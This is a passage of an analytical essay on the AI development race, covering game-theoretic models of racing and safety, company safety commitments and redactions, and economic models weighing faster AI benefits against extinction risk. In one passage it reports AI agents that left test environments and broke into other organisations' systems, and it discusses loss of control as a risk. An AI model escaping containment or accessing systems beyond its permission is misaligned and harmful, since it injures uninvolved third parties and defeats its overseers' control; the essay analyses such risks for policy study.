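Amodei favours legal limits over a halt. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's legislative proposals include a speed limit intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over making better AI systems. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

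Lifland thinks this does not go far enough. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

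They disagree partly about what is feasible. A slower pace is a real alternative only if governments could agree on it and check that companies complied. If only the most careful companies slowed down, the public would still face most of the race's risks and might also lose some of its benefits.

### One shared laboratory

Governments could instead pool their money and researchers in an international laboratory, like CERN in particle physics. This would avoid training several similar models. Suppose three companies would each spend $20 billion to reach the same point, while a joint laboratory would spend $20 billion once, saving $40 billion. If the results are worth $60 billion a year and the joint laboratory takes six months longer, the delay costs $30 billion, leaving a net gain of $10 billion. If it takes a year longer, the delay costs $60 billion, leaving a net loss of $20 billion.

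Delay is a danger for a joint project. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034. A single laboratory may also commit to one approach and have no competitor to show that another works better. But the Radiation Laboratory developed radar very quickly under central direction, so a joint project can be fast when its funders think the matter is urgent.

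Advanced AI might be shared openly or kept secret. CERN put the software for the World Wide Web into the public domain in 1993, so anyone could build on it. But governments that regarded advanced AI as a weapon would probably keep it secret, as the United States, Britain and Canada did with their joint work on the atomic bomb.

The most serious objection is that a single laboratory would concentrate power. Whoever controlled it could decide which countries and businesses got access, and those refused would have no rival to turn to. A joint laboratory might reduce this problem by licensing its models to competing firms, as AT&T did with the transistor, which would keep some pressure on prices. Licensing would not settle who controlled the unreleased models, but racing does not settle this well either, because it leaves the decision to whichever few companies are ahead.

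### Paying for particular uses

Governments could also leave the companies alone and spend more on the results they want. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates of the return on civilian research suggest that this can be an excellent investment, although their evidence predates AI doing much of the research. A health agency could pay for medical data, laboratory tests and clinical trials, and rent AI models to help with them. The European weather centre's system shows that a public body can also build a specialised AI without joining the race for the most capable general one.

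Some of the benefits may already be available from existing models. Nobody knew that Mythos could solve the unit-distance problem until Alpöge tried. Knowing that OpenAI had succeeded probably gave him a reason to try, but current models may be able to answer many other useful questions that nobody has asked.

General-purpose models could still beat specialised ones in medicine. If so, public money for medicine would work best alongside continued progress on general models, and would not replace it. But that money could reduce the benefits lost to a slower pace, because researchers would get more out of each generation of models before the next one arrived.

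Safety research needs public money for a different reason. A hospital will pay for a model that reads scans better, but few customers will pay extra for research that makes every company's models less likely to cause an accident.

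## Estimate what racing does to safety

Companies would have a stronger reason to pay for such research themselves if they had to cover all the damage from an accident. But an AI system can harm people who never bought it, and a company can lose no more than it owns. The safety externality is the part of the harm from an accident or misuse that falls on outsiders, which the developer therefore leaves out of its calculations.

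### Why a race adds to the problem

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and the developer would bear $1 billion of that in lawsuits, fines and lost sales. A test would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. That is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the developer. If the test costs $20 million, the developer will skip it even without rivals.

Racing makes delay more expensive for a developer. Suppose a cheaper test works equally well, so it still brings the developer a benefit of $10 million, but it costs $4 million and takes a month. A developer with no rivals would probably run it. In a race, the month's delay might also lose the developer $30 million in profits from customers who go to a competitor. The total cost would then be $34 million, and the developer would skip the test. Most of the $30 million would not be a loss to society,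 because the competitor would earn it instead.

If every company skips the test, none gains an advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and end up in much the same order. Hurrying also makes some precautions harder to carry out, however much a company spends on them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of security against unauthorised or accidental use of a system.

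Races between states have already killed bystanders this way. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an anthrax leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory that killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk.

### The precipice model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this reasoning into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

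score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level matters.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

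In the version with open information, all the teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the second team must make up for its lower capability by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most s − Δ, so that is the most it can expect to get. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

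s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, capped at 1, and still win. If it goes above Δ/e, the second team will beat it by taking fewer precautions.

For example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.3, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.2. Winning would be worth almost 0.2 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

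Both teams would prefer a careful race. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. Instead they can expect 0.2 and 0.1. But they cannot rely on each other to be careful, because if the leader chose complete safety, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.9, which is worth far more to it than 0.5.

This happens even though the teams lose everything in a disaster. A safety externality lowers the leader's safety level further. If outsiders bore enough of the harm that a team still got a payoff of 0.2 after a disaster, the same calculation would give the leader a safety level of Δ(1 − 0.2)/e, or 0.16.

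A bigger lead or less enmity makes the race safer. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6. With an enmity of 0.1, the safety level reaches 1 even if the lead is only 0.1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the model a promise by firms to share extremely large profits, which would leave the losers better off.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

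| Conditions | Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they shrink the leader's lead. When μ is 0.5, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.17 with two teams but 0.08 with five. Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. When μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

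More surprisingly, information can raise the risk. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation, including those in which it is so far ahead or behind that cutting corners would gain it nothing. If two teams learn that they are almost level, they know that a small cut in safety could decide the race, so they keep cutting. If they learn that they are far apart, they can take more precautions, but only until they are completely safe. In the third row of the table, teams without information already take every precaution, so information can only make them less careful.

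These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies, or how far ahead of one another they are, on the model's scale. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some don't, because safety work can help produce an AI that reliably follows instructions, which customers want.

### What later models change

In the precipice model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by giving each of two states a probability of winning:

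chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

Here k is a state's score and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If two states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent when m is 1, but to 99.3 per cent when m is 50. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the race is very decisive, letting states see each other's capabilities is riskier than letting each see only its own. Otherwise it is safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less. So a rule that makes AI companies disclose their progress could help or hurt, depending on how much the winner gains from a small lead. With AI companies only a few months apart, a slightly better model may win customers for a while without ending the contest, which would suggest that disclosure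 is safer. A race to automate AI research might be more decisive.

They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each side then relies partly on the other's precautions and gains less from its own. The relaxed assumption fits AI better, since several companies run similar models at the same time.

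Falling behind can itself be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is direct evidence that competition can change how much risk people take, but the players risked only their results in a game and had no engineers, regulators or customers to answer to.

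Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), question whether countries have to race. They argue that if superintelligence would be as powerful as advocates of a race believe, racing to build it would also be extremely dangerous, because it could provoke a war or lead to a loss of control. In their view, countries therefore face a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

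Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a country, holding back together is worth 60, losing to a rival is worth 20, and a disaster is worth nothing. If racing carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, racing against a country that holds back is worth 90, so each country will want to race. If the risk is 50 per cent, racing is worth only 50, and each would rather hold back if the other does too. But if a country expects its rival to race at that same risk, holding back is worth 10, while joining in gives it an even chance of winning and is worth 30.

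*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the view that racing is always the better choice, and adds that when one side races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. These arguments are strongest if leaders accept that the risk is high and can check what the other side is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who could not accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

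### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Real companies are harder to study than theoretical models, because a company can be careless for reasons unrelated to its rivals. To show that rivalry lowered safety, an evaluator needs to identify a precaution that a company weakened and give good reason to think the company would have kept it without competitors.

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

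Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

If Anthropic's own explanation is right, this shows that competition weakened a promise, but not that it weakened any safeguard in use. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower its existing protections, although it turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. A company that found a promise burdensome would also have a reason to blame its competitors when it broke that promise.

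OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

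The judgement about overall risk is the weakest of these conditions. Once a rival has released something dangerous, each later company's lower standards may add little risk by comparison. Each company could therefore meet the condition even if their adjustments together did a lot of damage. The clause permits OpenAI to lower its requirements, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so. The Decoder mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This fits the view that rivalry lowers safety, but OpenAI had also started to automate some tests, which could make reviews shorter without making them worse.

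Companies have also accepted delays. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs. Anthropic's training delay is another example. Leading companies evidently do not cut safety as far as they can.

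However, OpenAI was partly reacting to an accident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the changes: a security incident involving OpenAI's own models, and early signs that its next model might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

### Faster progress and hidden evidence

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which is that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speedup was probably due to AI helping with the research.

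METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

The redactions are good evidence that rivalry reduced openness, because Anthropic gave competitors' progress as the reason for them, but they are weaker evidence that rivalry reduced safety. They make METR's reasoning harder for outsiders to check and prevent other developers from learning from the redacted material. But publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race faster, so a company that cared only about safety might have redacted some of the same material.

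The speed-up itself does not show that Anthropic became less careful either. It leaves less time for safety work between models, although AI can speed up some of that work too.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company in a race might be slow to declare that it has crossed such a threshold, since that could bring extra work. Anthropic might also have interpreted uncertain measurements differently in good faith.

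*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission may soon open formal proceedings against both companies, whose AI agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The victims had no part in the tests, so this is further evidence of a safety externality, but it is little evidence about whether rivalry caused it. A laboratory with no competitors could also have underestimated what its agents could do. To blame rivalry, investigators would need to find, for example, that engineers had asked for stronger containment and managers had refused because a competitor was close.

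### Will customers and regulators punish carelessness?

Defenders of racing can reply that unsafe products are bad for business. A bank will not keep using an AI model that leaks its customers' details, and the developer may lose other clients too. Competition then rewards safety, because the bank can switch to another developer.

This works best when the harm falls on the customer and the customer can tell who caused it. It works much less well when the harm falls on strangers. For example, if an AI agent does its owner's work cheaply but sometimes damages other people's computers, the owner may still be quite satisfied with it.

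Even a likely setback might not deter developers from being careless. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careless developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions but risk a setback to themselves. Suppose two equally capable developers would each win half the time if both were careful, and that a careless one always beats a careful one unless it suffers a setback that ruins it. Against a careful rival, a developer does better by being careless unless the chance of a setback is more than 50 per cent, and the cost of precautions raises that threshold.

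Regulators can punish harm to outsiders. Stanciuc reports that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, which is $900 million for a developer with $30 billion in sales. In the earlier example, if the developer were certain to be fined that much when the damage occurred, its share of the damage would rise from $1 billion to $1.9 billion, and the month-long test would be worth $19 million to it instead of $10 million. That is still less than the $34 million the test costs in a race.

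Requiring every developer to run the test would work better than a fine. If competitors also had to wait a month, the developer would lose few customers to them, so the test would cost it little more than the original $4 million. A fine has to be large enough to outweigh the losses from delay, which a common rule can remove.

Such rules do influence companies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit Californian law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). But the AI Act exempts research, and Stanciuc notes that legal experts have questioned whether it covers accidents during internal tests. If it does not, companies could still save time by taking risks before a model goes on sale. The reply that regulators will make a race safe also depends on governments being willing to slow their own companies down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk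 of an AI Race* notes that opponents of regulation in the United States already cite the danger of losing ground.

### Safety research as a spillover

Competitors can use the safety methods that a company publishes, so defenders of racing can reasonably count this spillover as a benefit. Racing also brings money and talented people into the field and gives safety researchers more capable models to study.

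In the precipice model, whether sharing research improves safety depends partly on how much it narrows the lead. Suppose published research halves the time that precautions take, so that a team's score is c − 0.5s. The leader's safety level then becomes Δ/(0.5 × e). With a lead (Δ) of 0.1 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, the safety level doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. But if the same research also helps the second team catch up, and the lead shrinks to 0.05, the safety level falls back to 0.2.

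This can happen because safety research often makes AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training an AI on people's choices between examples of its behaviour, partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes. The same approach later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which intensified the race. Research that only helps to detect dangerous behaviour may be less likely to have this effect.

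The amount of safety research also has to keep up with the pace of development. Suppose that without a race, powerful AI would arrive in ten years, and researchers would publish 100 useful safety results a year, or 1,000 in all. If racing halves the time to five years, they must publish 200 a year to reach the same total. If the race raises the rate only to 150 a year, a defender of racing can correctly say that safety research sped up, but the total will be only 750. Some results may also need more time no matter how many people work on them, as clinical trials do.

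Racing can also discourage companies from sharing what they know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Anthropic's redactions show that even a company willing to let in outside reviewers will withhold evidence that might help a competitor.

Companies still disclose some failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says it publishes such mistakes partly so that other developers will check for them. These warnings are especially valuable because they can make other companies safer without making their models more capable. But a company doesn't need to be in a race to publish them. Airlines and their regulators, for instance, share the findings of accident investigations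 because every airline benefits from fewer crashes.

### Can a careful leader set the standard?

Some people at AI companies argue that if a careful company leads, it can take precautions without losing the race, and other companies will copy those precautions. The precipice model supports the first claim. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

But a company has to race to build such a lead, and its rivals may respond by racing harder. If its lead grows from 0.1 to 0.2 but enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, its safety level stays at 0.2. Leads in AI are also short, so a company that plans to use its lead for safety may have only a few months to do so.

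Some evidence suggests that standards spread. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to GovAI, Anthropic now promises to match competitors' protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. That could raise standards across the industry, as long as a competitor adopts the better protection first.

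But a leader's example can also weaken standards. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, other companies could more easily defend not having one. It would be hard to prove that this made any of them less careful, just as it is hard to prove that Anthropic's first policy led other companies to adopt their own.

The leading companies themselves doubt that setting an example is enough. Anthropic wrote in its policy that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. OpenAI recently proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before they take AI past agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said its own pause hurt its competitive position and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. The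 proposal does not yet specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

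## Weigh earlier benefits against harm that cannot be undone

After an ordinary accident, a developer can pay for the damage, improve its tests and carry on. Some of the accidents that AI researchers worry about would cause irreversible harm, a loss that later effort or money cannot repair, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Anyone who defends a race because of its side benefits needs a way to compare getting those benefits a few years earlier with a small chance of such a loss.

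### Why a final loss is different

After the telecoms crash, new owners ran the cables, most of the workers found other jobs, and internet traffic kept growing. Because society recovers from losses like this, it makes sense to average them with the gains from other booms. Suppose nine investment races each gain society $100 billion and the tenth costs it $500 billion. Society gains $400 billion overall, and the people who live through the loss can also enjoy the gains.

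If the tenth race causes extinction instead, nobody keeps the $900 billion from the first nine, and no further races can follow. The risk also accumulates: if each race carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, humanity has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty of them.

A calculation can still include such a loss, but the estimate has to cover everything people would have gone on to do and enjoy. Property damage and a year or two of lost income would be a tiny part of the total.

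### The value of waiting

When people cannot reverse a decision, it can be worth giving something up to delay it until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice, in each of two periods, between preserving a piece of land and permanently developing it.

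Suppose a government could dam a valley. A dam built now is worth $10 million in the first period and $60 million in the second. The untouched valley is worth nothing in the first period, but in the second it will turn out to be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances. Its average value is $50 million, so a planner who looks only at averages will build now and expect $70 million in total.

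A planner who waits will find out what the valley is worth before choosing. Half the time the planner keeps a valley worth $100 million, and half the time the planner builds a dam worth $60 million, for an average of $80 million. Waiting is better by $10 million, even though it gives up the dam's income in the first period. In general,

value of information = average of the best choices − best choice on average

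which is 80 − 60, or $20 million, in this case. The planner pays $10 million to get it.

Fisher shows that this result holds even if the planner does not dislike risk. But waiting helps only if the planner knows more about the valley by the second period. Otherwise, it just loses $10 million. Similarly, slower AI development has this kind of value only if researchers use the time to learn how dangerous the systems are or how to make them safer.

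### Adopting a technology while learning about it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a new technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. Any industry can switch to the technology, but if a disaster happens, some that have switched will be unable to switch back.

In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it will take 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance slightly. By their formula, it falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least damage, and add others as confidence grows. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

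If the technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology calls for slower adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

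Companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. The economist Joshua Gans argues that holding companies liable for harm they cause often works better than restricting them beforehand. That may be right for harms that a court can compensate, but no court could hold a company liable after human extinction.

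The estimates of 40 and 60 years depend on several guesses, and on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, early trials in a few industries become more valuable. The model also covers the technology's adoption rather than its development, so restricting use would not prevent an accident inside a laboratory, such as the escapes of AI agents from test environments.

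### The break-even risk

The earlier calculations credited a race with v × t, a benefit's yearly value multiplied by the number of years gained. The same product shows how much added danger the race could justify. If p is the probability of disaster that the race adds, and L is the loss if disaster happens, the race breaks even when v × t = p × L, so

break-even risk = (v × t) ÷ L

We can measure both the benefit and the loss in years of world income. Suppose AI raises world income by 2 per cent, which is more than $2 trillion a year, and racing brings this forward by two years. The gain is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 years of income, or about two weeks. If a disaster would cost 50 years of income, racing does more harm than good if it raises the risk of disaster by more than 0.04 ÷ 50, which is 0.08 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,250.

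If AI instead raises world income by 50 per cent, getting that increase two years sooner is worth a year of income, and the break-even risk rises to 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent.

These figures leave out the race's ordinary costs and harms, which would have to be subtracted from the benefit first, and they count only the risk that racing adds. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10 per cent. If that is right, a race that brings forward the 50 per cent benefit is not worth the risk if racing is responsible for more than a fifth of it. For the 2 per cent benefit, the limit is 0.8 per cent of the risk. Nobody has measured racing's share, but a share below 0.8 per cent would be surprising, since hurry gives developers reasons to skip precautions.

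### Discounting and future generations

The loss of 50 years' income is the most debatable number in the calculation. It depends on the discount rate, the rate at which a benefit counts for less with each year of waiting. If income grows forever, then

L = 1 ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a discount rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, L is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. Changing the gap between the two rates greatly affects the loss but hardly affects the value of a benefit that arrives in the next few years.

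| Discount rate minus growth | Loss, in years of income | Break-even risk, 2% benefit | Break-even risk, 50% benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.08% | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

In the model used in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people discount the future because they may die or humanity may go extinct before they can enjoy it. If humanity already faced a 2 per cent chance of extinction every year from other causes, it could expect only about 50 more years, so it would have less to lose from a dangerous race. Somebody who thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway may therefore accept risks that a more hopeful person would refuse.

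Even without counting future generations, 50 years of income may be too low a value for a life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from what Americans are willing to pay for safety. The usual figures imply that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. At that rate, certain death would be equivalent to losing more than 100 years of income, and the break-even risks would fall from 0.08 and 2 per cent to less than 0.04 and 1 per cent. But if AI saves lives, a defender of racing can value those lives at the same high rate.

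Counting future generations fully makes the loss from delay enormous, which seems to make an overwhelming case for speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated this loss by assuming that people could eventually settle the roughly ten trillion stars in our local group of galaxy clusters, with ten billion people around each. On that assumption, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

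Bostrom concludes, by contrast, that if all possible lives count equally, safety should come before speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is as bad as a delay of ten million years. In the formula, L becomes a billion years, and even the 50 per cent benefit justifies an added risk of only one in a billion.

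He reaches a different conclusion for those who think morality is mainly about people who already exist or will exist anyway. They also have a strong reason to avoid extinction, but they must weigh it against the chance that people alive now will die of old age before better technology can save them.

### The people who die during a delay

This second view supports the strongest case for speed. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

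He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it would therefore raise their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk of extinction below 97 per cent.

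That number is easy to misuse. Bostrom himself points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His later models allow for this caution and for the option of waiting. Waiting matters more here, because the alternative to a race is usually to build the same technology somewhat later.

When people can wait, the risk falls as safety research improves, but some of them die in the meantime. Leaving out caution and discounting, his formula for the best delay is

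delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is over nine years.

Bostrom's eight-month figure depends heavily on how he models death. He uses a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives people the right average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, so his model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Using the lower rate in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. On his other assumptions, the best delay is probably somewhat shorter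 than eleven years, because today's population would age during a long delay and its death rate would rise.

At the actual death rate, racing would save about 124 million people if it brought forward the end of all death by two years. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion. Counting only people alive today, racing therefore breaks even at an added extinction risk of 124 million ÷ 8.3 billion, or 1.5 per cent. This overstates the benefit of racing, since people would still die in accidents and new treatments would take time to test and distribute. But 1.5 per cent is far above 0.08 per cent, so a defender of racing who expects AI to save lives on this scale has a much better argument than one who expects only a richer economy.

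In *Full Speed Ahead*, Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's practical advice is more qualified. He suggests moving quickly towards very capable systems, then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years.

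A race can provide the speed, but it makes the pause harder, because the leader can pause for only a few months before rivals catch up. So Bostrom's argument supports a fast approach under somebody's control more than letting rivals race to the end. He also leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and these were his main reason for putting safety first in 2003.

### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

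Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, it adds a quarter as much as the one before.

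In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. If γ is 1, people should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not start at either value of γ, because Americans already value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, which is too much to risk for that growth.

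His second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a little more risk than fast growth does, because very rich people gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years don't lose their value in the same way in this model. When γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

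Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. This seems to contradict Bostrom's conclusion that concern for the future favours safety.

The contradiction largely disappears once AI can arrive later. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so he credits it with every future year of longer life. A race should be credited only with the years by which it brings AI forward. If the alternative is to adopt the same AI two years later without the added risk, his equations with γ at 2 give much lower limits on that risk. The limit falls from 4.9 to about 0.4 per cent for faster growth alone, from 29 to about 1.3 per cent if the death rate also halves, and from 91 to about 1 per cent in the case that gives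 most weight to future generations.

Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best choice while safety research is still lowering the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found some cases in which pausing was best. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. People who think extinction is worse, as many do, should accept less risk than Jones's figures allow.

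### What survival proves

The historical record could not include a technological race that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it. So we can't conclude that races are fairly safe just because humanity has survived every one so far, including the one that produced hydrogen bombs.

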